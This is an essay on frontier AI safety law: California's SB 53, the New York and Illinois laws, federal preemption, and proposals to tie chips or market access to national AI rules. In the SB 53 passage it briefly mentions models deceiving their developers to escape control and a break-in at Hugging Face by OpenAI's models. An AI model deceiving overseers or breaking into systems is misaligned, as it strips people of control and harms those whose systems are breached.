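State laws use authority over developers more predictably, because they apply to every company above a threshold and say in advance what it must do. California matters most, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Its law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

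- publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what safeguards they use and how they protect model weights, and then follow it
- publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

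The duty to report on internal use covers models that a developer keeps to itself, over which the EU has little leverage. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Its definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. It mostly requires a death or injury, but also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models might therefore not have qualified.

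New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could check whether a company follows its safety framework. Neither California nor New York requires such a check.

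New York and Illinois rely more on market access than California does, because most large developers are based outside those two states. But an American AI company can hardly stop serving New York. Companies are also likely to follow the strictest rule in all three states, since a company that has to send New York a report within 72 hours can easily send California the same facts.

The state fines are small. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that earns $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour, and the EU could fine the same company $300 million. The state laws therefore depend heavily on publicity and on a company's fear that broken promises will become evidence in other lawsuits.

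### Do the published frameworks apply worldwide?

SB 53 requires a developer's published framework to address its frontier models, not just its Californian customers, so the framework tends to cover what the developer does everywhere. A company can't limit its testing or the protection of its weights to California, just as it couldn't limit them to Europe. It could in principle promise stronger filters to American users, but it would then have to say publicly that customers elsewhere had weaker ones.

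As expected, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published for SB 53 in December 2025 all base safeguards on what a model can do, not on where its users live. All three companies had voluntary frameworks before California passed SB 53, so state law did not create this worldwide scope. The law's main contribution is to let a state attorney general act when a company breaks its own published rules.

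In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The model was on sale in many countries, so if a Californian ruling had required OpenAI to add the safeguards, foreign users would probably have received them too. The dispute shows that a vaguely worded framework is hard to enforce.

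SB 53 also allows a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The promise was part of a separate voluntary policy. State law makes such retreats more visible but does not set a minimum level of safety.

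Like the AI Act, these laws have little force against Chinese developers, which could ignore a fine if they have no staff or property in the United States. But most of the developers above the EU's computing threshold are American, so state laws apply to a large share of frontier developers without any foreign government's consent.

### Federal preemption

Tariffs can't deter these laws. Section 301 applies to foreign practices, and no customs border separates California from the rest of the country. Foreign governments could in theory retaliate against American exports, but they have little reason to object to safety requirements that fall mainly on American companies. The main threat to these laws is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

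Trump has tried to restrain state AI laws without new legislation. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue over these laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considered onerous. The Commerce Department was due to list such laws by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

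But an executive order does not preempt state law on its own, as the law firm Manatt explains in *The Coming AI Preemption War*. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Companies must keep obeying the state law in the meantime, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*.

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI law. This was apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The Colorado law concerns discrimination by AI systems, and the department argued that the law would itself force companies to discriminate, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging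 Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). That argument would be hard to use against a duty to report accidents. Manatt expects the government to attack California's SB 53 as compelled speech instead. This challenge is more plausible because SB 53 makes companies publish statements about their products, but it is untested.

Congress could override the states directly, but it has repeatedly failed to agree on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The proposals of 2026 combine preemption with federal duties:

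| Proposal | Federal duties or powers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | A federal framework for AI | Would override state laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 | Published safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports for the largest developers | Would override fewer state laws than the June draft |
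| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models | Would override state AI laws |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote both House texts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the first did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors revised it for seven weeks and narrowed its preemption of state laws, according to Capitol Releases. They say the FRONTIER Act would prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group ARI still objects that the bill overrides state protections and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

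The Senate draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), goes furthest. Such a law could provide the statutory process that the June export order lacked, if it set clear criteria and allowed appeals.

The effect of preemption on the worldwide influence of American safety rules would depend on what replaced the state laws. A ban on state regulation with no federal replacement would remove duties that now cover the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act would replace those duties with similar federal ones and extend the Illinois idea of independent audits to the whole country. Foreign users would benefit from either state or federal rules as long as developers kept selling the same models everywhere. But a single federal law would be easier to repeal than three state laws, and a president could decline to enforce it.

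None of these proposals had become law by early December. SB 53 was in force, and New York had opened registration for developers under the RAISE Act. After the midterm elections, Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January, though Trump could still veto a bill. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks Democratic control of Congress could bring a federal standard and closer ties with Europe.

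## Proposals to make chips or market access conditional on AI safety

No government yet denies a country chips or market access because that country's AI safety rules are too weak. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, mostly borrowed from treaties on other dangerous technologies.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed design. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose rules for frontier AI meet a common standard and whose regulators can enforce them. National regulators would inspect developers in their own countries, and the organization would inspect the regulators. A government with few technical staff could ask the organization to inspect companies for it. Leading developers would not have to show their methods to foreign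 inspectors, which should make their governments more willing to join.

Member governments, rather than the organisation, would impose the penalties. They would pass laws banning imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

To be certified, a country might have to license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations (a tenth of the EU's threshold), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre that served an unlicensed developer could lose its own licence.

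A government that joined would keep its companies' access to members' markets and chips, and could get help with regulation. Its developers would also no longer lose business to competitors in member countries with laxer rules. The trade incentive is weak at first because a handful of members can't withhold much, so the first members would need other reasons to join. The incentive grows with each new member.

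Trager and colleagues also suggest certifying only countries that themselves adopt the trade bans. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this rule a government that did not enforce the bans would lose its certificate. They acknowledge that the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Compliance with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But they concede that its effect on money laundering is hard to measure. Governments can also easily comply only on paper, as with the recent rush of unenforced bans on forced-labour imports. An AI certifier would therefore have to check whether a regulator had examined any models.

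### Making chip sales or treaty membership conditional

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using only chips as leverage. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country without certified regulation of frontier AI. He takes the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't accept international safeguards. Members would first register chips and audit where they went, then require security features in the hardware, and only later add the safety condition.

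Belfield gives good reasons for choosing chips. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take part at first, and the restrictions would cover less than 1% of high-end chips. New chips also make old ones obsolete within a few years, so a country that broke the rules after a delivery would still suffer from losing access to new ones. The agreement would be less secure against its own members, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that it seems difficult to protect shared export controls against a country that later decides to break them.

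The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had a similar structure, but its conditions concerned the security of chips and model weights.

A much more drastic proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and subject every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to inspection. Members could use AI infrastructure for permitted purposes, while non-members would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, explicitly allows only members to own or operate AI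 chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Their trade measures target countries other than the United States and China, so those two would have to join out of fear of the technology. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes using trade to pressure China as well. He expects China to reject any deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal under which both countries slow down. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also treats the gap in AI development between the two countries, which it puts at about seven months, as important to their willingness to sign. Salib's threat would be risky, because China has already used rare earths to make Washington postpone an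 export control.

| Proposal | What a government must do | What it could lose by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | License frontier models, their developers and large data centres | Sales of AI products to members, and possibly chip supplies |
| Belfield | Have certified regulation of frontier AI | Large purchases of the most advanced chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Stop large training runs and accept inspection of chips | Chips and chipmaking equipment, with sanctions or even attacks on facilities if it pursued superintelligence |
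| Salib | In China's case, agree with the United States to slow AI development | Trade with the United States |

The US and Chinese governments have not tied AI safety to chips in this way. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, but the talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Talks in May had ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

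### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

The best precedent for these proposals is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty's original trade clause, required members to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. It also required them to list products that contained the chemicals, so that they could ban those too. Members later extended the import ban to more substances.

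According to Brack, a country could escape the ban without joining the treaty if it submitted data and the members found that it was meeting the treaty's limits. The members applied this exemption to Colombia in 1992.

The members also considered a ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, according to UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties*. Trager and colleagues' import ban would have the same problem, because a customs officer can't tell from a car's brakes whether an engineer designed them with an uncertified AI model. A ban on selling the models themselves would be easier to enforce.

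Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the treaty in 1987. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations belonged. The trade ban made staying out less attractive, particularly for countries that exported refrigerators or air conditioners. But China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries pay for compliance. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and the trade ban probably worked as well as it did because joining was affordable.

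The chemicals were also unusually easy to give up. A few companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, could sell substitutes. Refrigerators still worked with a substitute coolant. American producers wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits, and Trager and colleagues say this probably contributed to the producers' support for the treaty.

AI chips also have few producers, but a developer that gives up a more capable model has no equivalent product to sell. Testing a model and protecting its weights cost the developer much less than not building it. The Montreal precedent therefore supports Trager's and Belfield's conditions better than MIRI's ban on large training runs.

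Aviation offers a simpler example of the same idea. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates whether other governments supervise their airlines according to international standards, and it can restrict the airlines of a country that fails. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in 2023. Pressure from one large market was enough, without a ban by all members, because Mexican airlines badly wanted American passengers. But the FAA was applying standards that nearly every country had already accepted, and no such standards exist for frontier AI.

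### What trade law permits

Chander's *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2021) argues that trade law applies to AI and that governments should regulate foreign AI. Which WTO agreement applies depends on what crosses the border. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers rules for products, such as robots that contain AI. It allows rules for safety and national security if they restrict trade no more than necessary, and it favours rules based on international standards. A model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, covered by the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). A government's duties under GATS depend partly on which services it has promised to open to foreign suppliers.

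Refusing AI from some countries while accepting it from others would normally break the WTO's rules against discrimination, so the government would need an exception. The WTO's agreements on goods (GATT) and services (GATS) both allow measures necessary to protect life or health. GATS also allows measures necessary to protect public order, if there is a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. To decide whether a measure is necessary, judges consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Even a necessary measure must not discriminate arbitrarily or be disguised protectionism.

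The *US–Shrimp* case shows how this works for rules about conduct abroad. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, and had negotiated seriously with some but not others. It had also refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the country was uncertified. The United States corrected these faults, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised measure.

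Trager and colleagues conclude that their trade restrictions would probably be legal if they followed agreed international standards and reduced the risks. They are probably right about the aim, but *US–Shrimp* exposes a weakness in certifying only countries. A careful developer in an uncertified country would be shut out despite its own precautions, like the fishing boat with turtle-safe nets. Members could let such a developer prove its own compliance, but that would reduce some of the pressure on its government.

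Public Citizen, an American campaign group that criticises trade agreements, calculates that governments relying on the general exceptions failed in 96% of attempts. The figure is a useful warning, but a government can lose a case, correct its rule and keep it, as the United States did in *US–Shrimp*.

Governments might also invoke the security exceptions. Trager and colleagues quote the broad part of the text, which allows action that a government "considers necessary" for its essential security, but the text limits such action to particular circumstances. Bot Populi's *What does trade have to do with AI regulation* lists these as nuclear materials, military supplies and wartime policy, omitting other emergencies in international relations, which the text also covers. The exception might cover chip exports to a military rival, but it would be a poor basis for excluding a friendly country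 because its AI regulator was understaffed.

These legal limits are weaker in practice because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. The United States blocked new appointments until too few members remained. A government that loses before a WTO panel can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that the body can't hear. The EU, China, Japan, Britain and several other WTO members have agreed to use a substitute appeal procedure among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

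A Chinese complaint about a European AI rule could therefore still lead to a binding WTO ruling, while the United States could block a ruling against its own chip conditions. The EU would also have little legal protection if the United States responded to a European AI rule with tariffs. For a government considering such a rule, retaliation would be a greater risk than a WTO ruling.

### If two blocs certify only their own members

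Suppose that bloc A, led by the United States, and bloc B, led by China, each certify their own members and refuse AI-related trade with non-members. A third country has AI-related trade worth 100 in total and must choose one bloc. Following bloc A's safety rules would cost it 20, while bloc B has no requirements. The numbers are invented.

| Trade with A | Trade with B | Value of joining A | Value of joining B | Choice | Highest compliance cost A could impose |
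|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 70 | 10 | A | 80 |
| 65 | 35 | 45 | 35 | A | 30 |
| 55 | 45 | 35 | 45 | B | 10 |

With a single worldwide certifier, the country would accept any rules that cost it less than 100, the value of all its trade, because it would lose that trade if it refused. With two blocs, it can refuse one bloc's rules and keep its trade with the other by joining it. Bloc A can therefore impose only rules that cost the country less than the difference between the value of its trade with A and the value of its trade with B. A country that depends heavily on one bloc still has a strong reason to comply with that bloc's rules, but one that trades about equally with both has almost none. To win over such countries, bloc A would have to weaken its rules or offer something else, such as cheap chips.

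The result would be better if countries could hold both certificates, because a country like Indonesia could then follow the stricter rules and trade with both blocs. Trager and colleagues' option of certifying only countries that ban trade with outsiders would strengthen enforcement in a single worldwide system, but with two systems it would make holding both certificates impossible and force countries to choose sides.

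Trade would put little pressure on the blocs' leaders, the United States and China, even though they have most of the frontier developers. If each certified itself and had little AI trade with the other, neither could lose much by weakening its rules.

The blocs might also compete on access to technology, not just on the strictness of their rules. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), about the body that China has proposed, contrasts small groups of like-minded countries that write rules for their members with broad coalitions built on access to technology, which attract more countries by requiring less agreement on values. A government that wants cheap models and data centres might well prefer joining a broad coalition to earning a certificate with strict requirements.

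Two blocs could still agree on a few minimum rules, such as protecting model weights and reporting serious incidents, and recognise each other's certificates for those rules. Trager and colleagues allow for something similar, with basic standards worldwide and stricter ones within groups of allies. The incident alerts Bessent proposed would be a small step in this direction. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, describes them as covering incidents that threaten national security. Both governments have reason to want to know about such incidents, whether or not they trade.

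### Objections and replies

Governments could use safety certificates to protect their own companies. Trager and colleagues would reduce this risk by limiting the standards to agreed minimums and giving seats on the organisation's board to independent experts and to countries without frontier developers. This might keep protectionism out of the standards, but member governments would still control the trade bans and could use them for other purposes, as Washington did with its forced-labour tariffs. Rivals would be suspicious even if governments didn't misuse the bans. In March 2026, Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* described Washington as packaging American-led technology, and even security standards, for export.

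Poorer countries might lose access to AI because they can't afford to regulate it. Trager and colleagues reply that the international organisation could inspect companies on their behalf, train their officials and help share safe AI. This is a good answer if rich members pay for it, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. Belfield accepts that his agreement could look arrogant and unfair, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent it. MIRI's treaty has a bigger legitimacy problem. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a council that at first included only the United States and China would run it by unanimous decision. The earlier draft had a council of 15 members, ten of them elected.

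Conditions on chips could also speed up the development of rival suppliers. Belfield replies that existing export controls already create this incentive, and that China is years away from making everything it needs. He also argues that his agreement would give China a way to regain access to chips that the controls deny it. But he wrote in September 2024. Washington has since agreed to license Nvidia's H200 for China without any safety condition, so China now has less reason to accept one. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, China also attached limits to its approval of some imports to continue its drive for self-reliance.

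More efficient training methods are harder to counter. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a developer that needs 27,000 chips today could get the same result with 1,000 in three years. Governments could lower the thresholds, but they would then have to monitor far more buyers, including universities and ordinary companies. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Trade leverage would do little to enforce those restrictions, because researchers can share ideas without shipping anything across a border.
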